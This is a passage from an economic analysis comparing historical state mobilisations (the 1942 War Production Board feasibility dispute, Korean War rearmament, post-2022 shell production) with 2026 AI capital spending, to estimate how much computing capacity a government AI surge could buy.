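None of these events led an American president to ask Congress for an AI budget on the scale of the Manhattan Project, so under this rule the United States has no date from which to count. Applying NASA's five years to DeepSeek's release would put the peak of a state surge in 2030, but that counts from the release instead of a decision to spend. The comparison with Sputnik may still prove apt, since the money for a Moon landing came only after Gagarin's flight.

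A more convincing trigger would be clear evidence that a rival had gained a military advantage from AI, particularly if the rival had used it against someone. A serious AI accident might alarm a government just as much, but officials could respond by restricting AI development instead of funding more of it.

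## When money runs ahead of factories, materials and labour

A government can approve the money for a surge and still get little for it. Suppose Veldria, the invented country from earlier, appropriates 20 billion crowns for a new programme but pays out only 12 billion in the first year. Its orders have raised the price of what it buys by 20%, so the 12 billion buys what 10 billion would have bought before. Civilians would otherwise have had 4 billion worth of those goods. Of the 20 billion, 8 billion is unspent, 2 billion went to higher prices, 4 billion bought goods that civilians would have used, and only 6 billion bought extra output.

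A state absorbs authorized money when it turns that money into extra real goods and labour. By this definition, Veldria absorbed less than a third of what its parliament authorized. Outsiders can rarely measure the split this precisely, but they can check for signs of each outcome.

| Outcome | What to check | When the sign misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Unspent money | Outlays ÷ appropriations; order backlogs | Ships and factories always take years to pay for |
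| Higher prices | Prices of the programme's inputs, compared with prices in general | Price controls hide the pressure; private hoarding can raise prices first |
| Displaced civilian use | Civilian output of the same goods, and civilian delivery times | A recession also cuts civilian output |
| Extra real goods | Physical deliveries, hours worked | Suppliers may be making only the easy items |

A backlog is most useful when measured in months of work, calculated by dividing unfilled orders by monthly shipments. The industry is growing if shipments rise along with the backlog, but if only the backlog rises, the new money has made buyers wait longer without increasing output.

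A low ratio of outlays to appropriations can make absorption look worse than it is. Hickman points out that the extra production for a government order first appears in the accounts as a rise in private companies' inventories, and only later as government spending. Factories that companies build with tax breaks or government loans don't appear in government spending at all.

### The feasibility dispute of 1942

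Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942 to manage American war industry under Donald Nelson, but the armed services placed their own orders. That month, the Board added up the services' plans for 1942 and got about $60 billion, 50% more than the $40 billion it thought the country could produce, according to *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history of the war agencies.

The economist Robert Nathan led the Board's small Planning Committee. Its head of research was Simon Kuznets, who had done more than anyone to develop the American national accounts. The Committee forecast national income and worked out how much of it could go to war. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) give the Committee's estimates from February 1942. The last row is what remains after subtracting both kinds of war spending.

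| $ billion | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected national income | 105–110 | about 125 |
| Feasible munitions and war construction | 40 | 60 |
| Forces' pay and subsistence | 7 | 10 |
| Left for everything else | 58–63 | about 55 |

Any munitions beyond the feasible amount would have to come out of the last row, which covered food, clothing, housing, railways and civilian government. Spending more money couldn't raise this limit, because the table's dollar figures represented the workers, machines and materials available.

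In December 1941 the plans were still within what the economy could produce. The services had scheduled $27 billion of munitions for 1942, and equipping an army of 3.6 million would add $8 billion. But by February new plans for merchant ships, warships, factories and aid to allies had raised the schedule to $47 billion. Nelson decided to aim for it anyway.

*Full Tide of War* explains how an impossible production target could reduce output by overloading industry. Each supply officer placed contracts wherever he could find a producer. Producers hired workers and ordered machines and steel, and their suppliers had to expand too, so they ordered more machines and steel. Eventually everyone was short of something. In the summer and autumn of 1942, scores of production lines, perhaps hundreds, stopped briefly because materials had run out.

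The shortages also left materials in the wrong places. Some shipyards held steel they couldn't use for 18 months while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels to fight submarines. Factories ran ahead of schedule on easy items and behind on hard ones, although the forces needed both. If a country makes 100 tank hulls but only 60 engines, it can finish only 60 tanks, and the steel in the other 40 hulls doesn't help the war effort.

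By October the Committee had raised its estimate of what the country could produce in 1943 to $75 billion. The services' objectives, including what they expected to carry over from 1942, came to $97 billion, or 29% more. (*Full Tide of War* gives $115 billion, which may include pay and food.) A count of materials also showed that supplies of copper would fall 26% short and aluminium 14%.

Cutting everything by the same proportion wouldn't work. Kuznets calculated that aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies would take $49 billion of the $75 billion if the government didn't cut them. Everything else would have to fall from $48 billion to $26 billion, and much of that cut would come from the ground Army. The Committee argued that the country lacked the ships to send several million soldiers overseas anyway.

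General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organisation, had already dismissed the Committee's report in September, recommending that it be "carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men". When the Board discussed the report on October 6, he conceded that the services would probably meet their 1942 objectives three months late, but objected that new targets would mean recalculating the whole Army programme. Thomas Blaisdell, a member of the Committee, thought that planning for a three-month delay already meant admitting that the objectives were too high.

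Somervell had some reason to doubt economists' ceilings, because American industry beat the 1942 estimate by about 10%. But that was too little to close the 29% gap, and the extra output did not increase the supply of copper.

Kuznets suggested that the services keep their objectives but take longer to meet them, which he thought would provoke less opposition than a formal cut and work just as well. On October 13 the Board resolved that the programme was beyond the country's capacity. Six days later Nelson asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, to choose what to postpone until 1944. In late November the Chiefs reduced the 1943 programme to about $80 billion. The Army's 1942 programme had fallen from $62 billion in February to $31 billion by November 12, roughly what industry actually delivered.

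*The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) treats the dispute between economists and generals as a turning point in deciding how large the forces would be. The economists forced a change in strategy by showing that the generals' combined plans required more than the country could produce.

Even the $75 billion ceiling was probably too high. Munitions production in 1943 was $56.4 billion by the Board's index. Adding the military and industrial construction listed in *Industrial Mobilization*, a history of the wartime economy, brings the total to about $61 billion, not counting machinery for the new plants. That is close to the Committee's first estimate of $60 billion. Physical limits didn't cause all of the shortfall, though, since the services had begun to cancel orders by the end of the year.

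Aircraft targets were further off. In October 1942 planners expected existing factories and those under construction to build about 107,000 planes in 1943. A joint aircraft committee recommended a target of 125,000 anyway, and the year's schedule ended up at 86,000.

### Rationing steel, copper and aluminium

Reducing the total didn't determine which factory would get the next ton of copper. Priority ratings didn't limit how much anyone could order. Officials also gave the top rating to almost every request they reviewed, so the Board had to create higher ones. By 1942 a factory could have an excellent rating and still get no metal.

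In November 1942 the Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed quantities instead. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, describe how it worked:

1. Seven agencies, including the Army and the Navy, estimated how much steel, copper and aluminium their programmes needed.
2. The Board compared the total with expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
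3. Each agency cut its programme to fit its allotment, then divided the metal among its main contractors.
4. Each contractor received an allotment number, which worked like a ration coupon. It passed part of its allotment to its subcontractors, and so on down to the mills that supplied the metal.

In the fourth quarter of 1943, for example, the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, 27.5% more than the expected supply. The Board allotted 16.9 million, still about 10% more than it expected the mills to produce. It may have done so to keep pressure on the mills.

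The Board needed to control only three metals because hardly any weapon could do without them. An agency that couldn't get copper for extra shells had no reason to order extra explosives or hire extra workers. The plan still took an enormous amount of paperwork. Carbon steel alone had 13 categories, and the Board had about 20,000 staff.

Many historians credit the plan with the jump in munitions production from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think it came too late to explain the jump. The plan started on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, when monthly munitions production was already at 86% of its wartime peak. Copper production had peaked in June. In the third quarter the agencies passed on only 93% of the carbon steel they had received, which suggests that steel was no longer very scarce. Nathan himself had predicted in October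 1942 that the plan would do little for production in 1943.

Their own explanation is that factories take time to build, and the timing supports it. Spending on factory construction doubled to almost $8.5 billion in 1942, then started to fall after the third quarter, according to *Industrial Mobilization*. Much of the 1943 jump in output would then have come from plants the government had paid for a year or more earlier. The monthly figures can't show what would have happened without the plan, and its announcement may have discouraged some inflated orders before April. The cuts of November 1942 probably mattered more, because rationing is much easier once demand is close to supply.

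The plan also did little about components. A shipyard could have all the steel it needed but no valves. In February 1943 the Board began to approve delivery schedules for the scarcest parts, and for some it decided which factory would fill each order. It also tried to track parts through every layer of subcontractors, but gave up a year later because the paperwork took too long.

New factories were also slow to become efficient. Kuznets estimated that in the first half of 1943 war industries were only about 75% as efficient as comparable civilian industries had been in 1939. Practice helped a great deal. The time needed to build a Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, fell from 105 days in July 1942 to just over 50 within a year. A state building quickly should expect its early spending to buy less than its later spending, even if prices stay the same.

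### Unspent money in the Korean War

Funding again outpaced production after North Korea invaded the South in 1950. American defence outlays were $23.6 billion in fiscal 1951, according to budget tables, about half the $48.2 billion Truman had endorsed. For fiscal 1952 he planned a $60 billion military programme, but outlays reached only $46.1 billion. Over the two years, more than a third of the planned money remained unspent.

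The services could keep most of those balances past the end of the year to pay for goods that arrived later. In February 1953 President Eisenhower told Congress that the government had accumulated more than $80 billion of authority for future payments. That was more than the federal government spent in fiscal 1953.

A shortage of machine tools delayed much of the work, especially on jet engines. Contractors couldn't start production without these machines, which cut and shape metal parts. Toolmakers had shrunk after 1945, when surplus tools from wartime factories flooded the market, and they needed machine tools themselves to expand. To speed up toolmaking, the government used "pool orders", promising to buy a certain number of tools if no contractor did, so that toolmakers could start work before they had customers. In July 1951 it also brought back a version of the Controlled Materials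 Plan.

Truman's budget of January 1952 then stretched out the programme, moving the Air Force's target of 143 wings, its main fighting units, from 1954 to 1955. Kuznets had suggested this remedy ten years earlier, and it kept the build-up from demanding more than industry could deliver. Officials also feared that rushing to finish by 1954 would fill the Air Force with aircraft that would soon be obsolete and leave the factories idle afterwards. AI hardware ages even faster, so it might be a mistake for a government to buy all its chips in one year.

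### Artillery shells since 2022

US production of 155-millimetre artillery shells fell behind schedule despite billions of dollars from Congress. It should have been easy to expand, since armies have used this calibre for more than a century. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States made about 14,000 of these shells a month. The Army set a target of 100,000 a month by the end of 2025. In the summer of 2025 output was about 40,000 a month, and the Army expected to reach its target in mid-2026. Output had nearly tripled in a little over three years, a ramp factor of about 1.4 a year, but was still 60% below the target.

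In March 2023, the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year. By the deadline it had delivered about half, and it took until late 2024 to supply the rest. Governments caused some of the delay by arguing over whether to buy shells from outside Europe. European companies also had contracts with other customers and were reluctant to build factories without long-term orders.

A new factory takes time to reach full production, even with money and orders in place. Rheinmetall, the German arms company, began building a shell factory at Unterlüß in February 2024 and opened it 18 months later, which is fast. But it didn't expect to reach full production of 350,000 shells a year until 2027.

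Shells also need explosives and propellant. The United States stopped making TNT in the 1980s and relied on imports, including from Poland. In November 2024 the Army ordered a new TNT plant in Kentucky, due for completion in 2028. The factories that make shell bodies could in principle expand much faster than that, but they would then lack the explosives to fill the shells.

Officials often quote Europe's production capacity, meaning what its factories could make in a year with enough workers and materials, and newspapers then report it as actual production. Deliveries are a more reliable figure. The same confusion will affect AI, where companies announce data centres by the gigawatt years before anyone connects them to a power supply.

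### The bottlenecks in AI

AI companies' orders have already run into these limits without a surge in government spending. The table gives rough ranges for waits in late 2025 and early 2026. Waits vary a lot between suppliers and regions, and an established customer may wait much less than a new one.

| Input | Wait for a new buyer | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | About a year | 2–3 years for a factory in Taiwan, 4 or more for a first one elsewhere |
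| Advanced packaging | About a year | 1–2 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | A year or more | 2–3 years |
| Large gas turbines | 4–7 years | 2–3 years |
| Large transformers | 2–4 years | 2–3 years |
| Grid connection | 3–7 years in busy regions | Up to 10 years for a long power line |
| Electricians | Months, by outbidding other employers | 4–5 years of apprenticeship |
| Researchers | Months, by outbidding other employers | 5 years or more for a doctorate |

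Advanced packaging joins a processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. A finished processor that lacks either the packaging or the memory is useless for training a large model.

The market for memory chips shows most of the signs of spending that outpaces what industry can absorb. By the end of 2025 the main manufacturers had sold most of their high-bandwidth memory for 2026. They had also moved production towards AI, so there was less ordinary memory for phones and personal computers, and its price rose steeply. In December 2025 the American manufacturer Micron announced that it would stop selling Crucial-brand memory to consumers in order to supply larger customers. Some AI spending was therefore raising prices and displacing other buyers. A state that added its own orders would have added to both effects in the short run.

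A government could do quite a lot about power without waiting for new factories. Many grid delays come from studies, permits and disputes over who pays, and officials can shorten these delays. Power systems also have to meet demand on the hottest and coldest days of the year, so they have spare capacity most of the time. A data centre could connect sooner if it agreed to run on batteries or reduce its load during the few hours of peak demand.

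The United States did something similar in the Second World War. It halted work on all but the most urgent power stations in 1942 to save materials, and linked private and public systems into large pools so that electricity could go where industry needed it. Generating capacity grew by only 26% between 1939 and 1944, according to *Industrial Mobilization*, but the country never had to restrict consumption for lack of power. A modern grid probably has less spare capacity than the American grid had just after the Depression, and new lines would still take years.

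Priority orders could move a state's data centres to the front of the queue for turbines and transformers. They wouldn't increase the supply of either, at least at first, so a hospital or a housing development would wait longer. Priority worked well for the Manhattan Project partly because the project needed the highest rating for so few orders. It would work much less well for an AI programme that needed a large share of the country's transformers.

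Chips are harder to command. Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An American priority rating has no legal force over a factory in Taiwan. The United States could offer more money or apply diplomatic pressure, but AI companies already buy much of the output, so outbidding them would mostly move chips from private AI projects to the government's own.

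More money hardly shortens some delays. A wafer, the disc of silicon that holds the chips, takes three months or more to go through hundreds of processing steps, and a new factory needs many more months to reduce its share of defective chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024, despite the promise of billions of dollars in subsidies. A government could pay for several factories at once, but they would compete for the same ASML machines and experienced engineers.

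Higher pay draws electricians from other building sites and researchers from other laboratories within months, but this helps one programme at the expense of another. Immigration can quickly increase a country's supply of skilled workers if the government issues visas. Training newcomers takes years, and a recent graduate can't replace someone who has already run large model-training jobs. The 2,800 soldiers the Army released to work in copper mines during the Second World War already knew how to mine.

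As in 1942, the scarcest input sets the limit. A programme with chips for 8 gigawatts of data centres but power for only 5 can run only 5, and the remaining chips lose value in storage. To avoid this, a government would have to do what Kuznets did and convert its budget into megawatts, wafers and workers before announcing a target. Since a chip factory takes at least two years to build, a budget voted in late 2026 would have to rely on factories already built or under construction until at least late 2028.

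## AI spending in 2026 set against the benchmarks

The five largest American builders of data centres expect to invest about $800 billion in 2026, almost all of it private money. That is about 2.5% of American GDP, roughly six times the Manhattan Project's peak share and three times NASA's during Apollo. Some of the money pays for warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and sites abroad, so the share going to AI inside the United States is lower, probably between 1.4% and 2% of GDP, but still well above that of either programme.

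### What companies are spending

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, and projects more than $800 billion for 2026. An Irish Times column on the paper gives the totals as $416 billion for 2025 and $801 billion for 2026, so spending would nearly double in a year.

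Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, compare the same five companies' capex with GDP.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex ($ billion) | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Their 2025 total is lower than Van Nieuwerburgh's probably because they use fiscal years for Microsoft and Oracle, which end in June and May. When spending is growing this fast, a few months make a big difference. The 2027 column is their own estimate, since none of the companies had given a formal figure.

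Company reports from late October show that the 2026 forecasts are roughly on track. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts third-quarter capex for the four largest companies, excluding Oracle, at over $210 billion, up 84% from a year earlier. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) gives $207 billion. The gap matches the difference between two published figures for Amazon, one of which includes finance leases (long-term rentals that accountants treat much like purchases).

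The four companies spent over $515 billion from January through September, or about 1.6% of the whole year's GDP. They expect to reach $720–740 billion by December. Adding the $65 billion that Wachter and Wachter give for Oracle brings the total to $785–805 billion. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

The five-company total leaves out some large builders. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report, says SpaceX plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027. SpaceX owns the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, though some of the 2026 money may be for rockets.

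Growth at this rate is getting harder to finance. According to the Irish Times column, the five companies' capex will exceed their cash from operations by $93 billion in 2026, whereas in 2025 it was $187 billion less than that cash. The four largest lost about $900 billion in market value after their October reports. Amazon and Google still told investors that they would spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely.

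### Why estimates of the GDP share differ

Published estimates of AI spending range from under 1% to 3.5% of GDP, mostly because they count different things. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, gives the lowest estimate, and Apricitas, an economics newsletter, gives the highest. Estimates from two financial firms, TS Lombard and Apollo Global Management, fall in between. Roeloffs (2026) reports TS Lombard's in *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*, and Edwards (2026) quotes Apollo's in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*.

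| Estimate | What it counts | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Juniewicz | AI-related data centres, computers and networks in the US, first quarter of 2026 | about 0.8% |
| Juniewicz | All computing infrastructure in the US, same quarter | about 1.5% |
| Roeloffs (TS Lombard) | AI and data-centre infrastructure in the US, 2026 | about 2% |
| Edwards (Apollo) | Capex of the largest cloud companies, as forecast in February 2026 | about 2% |
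| Wachter and Wachter | All capex of five companies worldwide, 2026 | 2.4% |
| Apricitas | Data centres, computers and all software in the US, undated | about 3.5% |

Companies report one capex figure for the whole world, so dividing it by American GDP overstates their spending in the United States as a share of GDP, as Wachter and Wachter acknowledge. The global figure is still useful for measuring how much American companies can mobilize.

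The companies' capex figures include spending unrelated to AI. Amazon's capex, for example, includes delivery warehouses. Its cloud business accounted for about two-thirds of Amazon's capex in the third quarter, and some of that was for customers who don't use AI. The five companies were already investing $155 billion in 2022, before the AI boom.

Of the $1 trillion a year that Apricitas counts, more than $750 billion is software development. Most of that would exist without AI, so the 3.5% figure far overstates AI spending.

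**Imported chips.** When an American company buys a server made in Taiwan, statisticians add it to investment and subtract it as an import, so the purchase itself adds nothing to GDP. According to a Federal Reserve paper cited in The Irish Times, spending on computers, software and data centres added more than a percentage point to annualized growth in early 2026, but higher net imports of the same goods subtracted half a point. AI spending can therefore equal 2% of GDP and still add little to GDP.

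A comparison of AI capex with a wartime budget should include imports, because the buyer still has to pay for them. But because some of the spending goes to imports, a dollar of AI capex uses fewer American workers and materials than a dollar spent on the Manhattan Project, which built almost everything in the United States.

### Epoch AI's method

Epoch AI avoids most of these problems by starting from national statistics instead of company accounts. Epoch AI adds three kinds of private investment inside the United States:

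1. **Computers.** It takes business investment in computers and related equipment, extends the 2015–2022 trend in its share of GDP to the present, and attributes everything above the trend to AI.
2. **Buildings.** It uses the Census Bureau's monthly survey of data-centre construction.
3. **Networking.** The official series mixes data-centre switches with ordinary telecoms equipment, so Epoch makes its own estimate. The supplier Arista had 19% of the world market for data-centre Ethernet switches in late 2025, and its sales imply a market of about $36 billion a year. Epoch assigns 70% of that to the United States, or about $25 billion, and adds a separate estimate for InfiniBand, a rival technology sold by Nvidia.

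Networking is less than 0.1% of GDP based on the Ethernet figures, so even a large error there would hardly matter. The trend for computers is less reliable. The method undercounts AI spending if companies have cut back on ordinary office computers to pay for AI, and overcounts it if they have bought more of them for other reasons. Epoch did check that the growth tracks both American imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to American customers.

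The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* argues that official statistics probably miss part of what the five big companies invest. If so, Epoch's figure is also too low.

Fitzgerald's figures from company accounts imply that the four largest companies spent about $133 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or about $530 billion at an annual rate.

| Step | $ billion a year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
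| Four companies' capex, first quarter of 2026 | 530 | 1.7% |
| After subtracting their 2022 capex of $150 billion | 380 | 1.2% |
| After keeping only the 70% spent in the US | 266 | 0.8% |

The result matches Juniewicz's 0.8%, partly by luck, since the calculation leaves out Oracle, SpaceX and smaller builders. Still, the match suggests that the two kinds of evidence don't really conflict. Most of the gap between 0.8% and 2.4% comes from geography, spending unrelated to AI and the rapid growth since March.

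Applying the same steps to the five companies' $801 billion gives about 1.4% of GDP for all of 2026. TS Lombard's 2% is a reasonable upper figure, since it covers more builders. Forecasters should start from 1.4% to 2% when estimating what the American economy already devotes to AI, and from 2.5% when estimating what American companies spend worldwide.

### A projection of 3.6% of GDP until 2032

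Van Nieuwerburgh projects that investment in American AI infrastructure will average 3.63% of GDP from 2025 to 2032, a total of $10.3 trillion. He starts from the cost of a 200-megawatt campus, which is $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. Of that $8.2 billion, $2.2 billion is for the building, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment.

EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports that he expects 182.8 gigawatts of the planned capacity to open by 2032 and another 117.2 gigawatts to open later. He expects builders never to finish 226.9 gigawatts, more than two-fifths of the planned capacity. Even so, by 2032 the country would add more than three times the 57 gigawatts that CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* gives as installed today.

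The 183 gigawatts cost only about $7.5 trillion at his price. The other $2.8 trillion must be money spent before 2033 on projects that open afterwards, and it accounts for about one percentage point of the 3.63%. Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft did not include such spending. It multiplied 200 gigawatts by the same price, spread the resulting $8.2 trillion over eight years, assumed that nominal GDP would grow by 5% a year, and got 2.8% of GDP. Much of the apparent increase between March and September therefore comes from counting spending on these later projects.

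Spending in the early years is below the 3.63% average. If the five companies' shares of about 1.4% in 2025 and 2.5% in 2026 approximate the total, the remaining six years would have to average 4.2%.

The projected spending may be hard to sustain. CNA reports an estimate that the AI industry would need about $3.7 trillion of annual revenue by 2032 to earn the expected return. OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn around $100 billion, and revenue would have to grow from that level by about 80% a year. The projection is best read as the cost of current plans if customers pay for them.

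Van Nieuwerburgh compares his figure with spending on railways, which took 2.24% of GDP a year from 1870 to 1890, and on telecoms, which took 1.10% from 1996 to 2003. He says the historical figures use different bases and the railway figure leaves out locomotives and carriages, so AI spending may exceed railway spending by less than it appears to. AI also would not be the largest private boom, since Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, puts American house-building at 6.6% of GDP in 2005.

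### How AI compares with the state programmes

The table sets the five companies' worldwide capex beside the earlier cases. The ramp factors cover the periods in brackets.

| Case | Peak share | Share gain (points) | Ramp factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | 0.4 | 2.7 (budget, 1943–44) |
| Apollo | 0.4% | 0.4 | 2.2 (budget, fiscal 1961–64) |
| NASA | 0.8% | 0.6 | 1.3 (share, fiscal 1961–66) |
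| Korean War rearmament | 14.1% | about 9 | 1.4 (share, 1950–53) |
| Second World War | 42% | 40 | 2.1 (share, 1940–44) |
| AI, five companies | 2.4% in 2026, still rising | 1.8 | 1.4 (share, 2022–26) |

AI investment has passed the Manhattan Project and NASA by every reasonable definition. Juniewicz's narrow figure for the first quarter of 2026 equalled NASA's peak, and spending has risen a lot since. The comparison slightly understates AI's lead because capex leaves out most running costs.

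Individual companies have reached this scale too. Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 is about 0.7% of American GDP, Alphabet's 0.6%, Microsoft's 0.5% and Meta's 0.4%. A "Manhattan-sized" government AI budget in 2026 would be smaller than what Amazon plans to spend. However, the company figures are worldwide totals for all purposes, and none of the companies is devoting its whole budget to one model the way the Manhattan Project did to one weapon.

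The Korean War rearmament raised defence spending by about 9 percentage points of output, five times the increase in AI spending since 2022. In 1951 alone it added 4.9 points, compared with 1.2 points for AI in 2026.

AI spending has grown more impressively in the past year than its ramp factor since 2022 suggests, because that period includes a flat year in 2023. Its share of GDP doubled between 2025 and 2026, slightly faster than the defence share grew in the first full year of the Korean War. The doubling happened without an attack or a vote in Congress, and the 2025 share was already three times the Manhattan Project's peak.

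### Two older forecasts in different units

In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that total AI investment could exceed $1 trillion a year by 2027, or about 3% of American GDP. He assumed that investment would double every year from about $150 billion in 2024, which gave roughly $500 billion for 2026.

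Aschenbrenner's forecast has held up very well, and was too low for 2026 if TS Lombard's estimate of $800 billion worldwide is right. For 2027, Wachter and Wachter expect spending of 3.4% of GDP from five companies alone, and Slok reports a consensus of about 3% a year from 2027 to 2029. Aschenbrenner's 3% divides worldwide investment by one country's GDP, so it should be compared with the 2.4% or 2.5% for 2026, not with Epoch's figure. His later forecasts of $2 trillion for 2028 and $8 trillion for 2030 are still untested, and reaching them would require much faster growth than the consensus Slok reports implies.

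Aschenbrenner separately forecast that the largest single training cluster would use about 1 gigawatt and cost tens of billions of dollars in 2026, rising to 100 gigawatts and more than $1 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre, and Epoch's September 2026 ranking put it at about 946 megawatts. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price, a site that size would cost about $39 billion, so this forecast for 2026 was also close.

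Cotra's cap of 1% of GDP, now about $315 billion, applies only to the computing cost of one training run. Suppose a developer used all of a $39 billion data centre for 100 days, and the equipment lasted six years, the usual life Google gives for its servers. The run would use up about $2 billion of the equipment's value, plus electricity. That is less than a hundredth of the cap, although the industry's total investment is more than twice the cap.

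### What governments themselves spend

Public AI budgets are much smaller than companies' AI spending and much harder to measure. Companies report every quarter what they have spent, whereas governments mostly publish requests, funds and targets, and many don't separate AI from other computing.

By its own count, the US government spends roughly $3 billion a year on civilian AI research. The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025. For fiscal 2026, it requested $13.4 billion for the broader category of autonomy, mostly for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Civilian research plus the $1.8 billion request equals less than 0.02% of GDP. Using the $13.4 billion request instead raises the total to about 0.05%. According to press reports, the Pentagon requested more than $50 billion for autonomous warfare in fiscal 2027. Even if Congress approved all of it and every dollar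 counted as AI spending, it would be less than 0.2% of GDP.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal AI programme, by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. It directs the Department of Energy to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform where researchers can train AI models and use them to run experiments. An executive order can't appropriate money, and this one made the work subject to funding from Congress. The department announced about $320 million for the mission in December 2025 and offered a further $293 million in the spring of 2026. Together these come to about 0.002% of GDP, one two-hundredth of the Manhattan Project's peak share. Companies also supply chips and staff to the laboratories, so the mission's resources are larger than its budget.

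These budgets leave out tax breaks. Many US states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, and a 2025 federal law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment at once. Such tax breaks let a government heavily support a private build-up without an AI programme appearing in its accounts.

China's government probably spends a much larger share. In 2025 Bank of America estimated that Chinese AI capex would reach 600–700 billion yuan that year, with the government supplying about 400 billion, or nearly 0.3% of China's GDP. That is not far below the Manhattan Project's peak share, but it is one bank's forecast, and nobody outside the government can check it. Official announcements are hard to convert into yearly spending. For example, a state-backed venture fund announced in March 2025 aims to raise 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, partly from private investors, which would average less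 than 0.04% of GDP a year. Export controls also limit the chips China can buy. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

In February 2025 the European Union announced a plan to mobilize €200 billion for AI, of which companies and investors had pledged €150 billion. Newspapers often report the total as if it were a budget. The plan included €20 billion for "gigafactories", which are large data centres for training models. If the EU spent that over five years, it would come to about 0.02% of its GDP a year.

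In the Gulf, public and private money are hard to separate. The Abu Dhabi investment company MGX and the Saudi AI company Humain both belong to the state or its funds, but they invest for profit and put some of their money into American companies. The Emirati and Saudi economies are also small enough for one project to equal a noticeable share of GDP. A 1-gigawatt campus, the size planned for Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, would cost about 7% of the Emirates' annual GDP at Van Nieuwerburgh's price, although construction would take several years and foreign partners might pay for part of it.

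## Working out what a state AI surge could add

The Korean War rearmament, repeated in the American economy of 2026, would multiply AI spending by about 5.5. But it might only slightly more than double the chips and data centres the country gets each year, because such a large order would push up prices. To estimate a surge, a forecaster therefore has to follow the money from a share of GDP all the way to computing power:

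1. Find current GDP and current AI spending.
2. Choose a share gain and a time to peak from a historical case.
3. Spread the gain over the years between the decision and the peak.
4. Add private AI spending, minus whatever the state's spending displaces.
5. Correct for higher prices to get real quantities, such as chips or gigawatts.
6. Convert the chips into FLOP.

### Three surges in the 2026 economy

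The St. Louis Fed's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment* put US GDP at an annual rate of $32.5 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that GDP then grew at an annual rate of 6.2% before adjusting for inflation, which brings it to about $33 trillion. A private baseline of 2% of GDP, at the upper end of estimates for AI investment inside the United States, is $660 billion a year.

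If private spending continues unchanged, then:

spending multiple = (private share + share gain) ÷ private share

The three share gains below come from NASA, the Korean War rearmament and American defence spending after 1940. The last column uses Van Nieuwerburgh's price of $41 billion per gigawatt of data-centre capacity.

| Surge | Share gain (points) | New money a year | Total AI share of GDP | Spending multiple | Capacity the new money buys a year, at 2026 prices |
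|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-size | 0.8 | $264 billion | 2.8% | 1.4 | 6 GW |
| Korea-size | 9 | $2,970 billion | 11% | 5.5 | 72 GW |
| Second World War-size | 35 | $11,550 billion | 37% | 18.5 | 282 GW |

The largest surge costs 44 times as much as the smallest, but its spending multiple is only 13 times as large, because all three totals include the same $660 billion of private money.

The more companies already spend, the less a state surge would multiply total spending. In 2022 the five largest builders of data centres invested 0.6% of GDP, which the three surges would have multiplied by 2.3, 16 and 59. If private spending reaches 3.4% of GDP in 2027, as Wachter and Wachter estimate for the five companies worldwide, the multiples will fall to 1.2, 3.6 and 11. The state could still add just as many dollars, but companies would already have made more of the increase.

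State money can also displace private money. A company might cancel a data centre if the government builds one nearby, or if it expects the government to take over the best projects. Displacement matters most for small surges. If every dollar of an Apollo-size programme replaced a private dollar, total spending wouldn't rise. Even if a Korea-size surge displaced all private AI investment, total spending would still be 4.5 times the old level.

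### The yearly path

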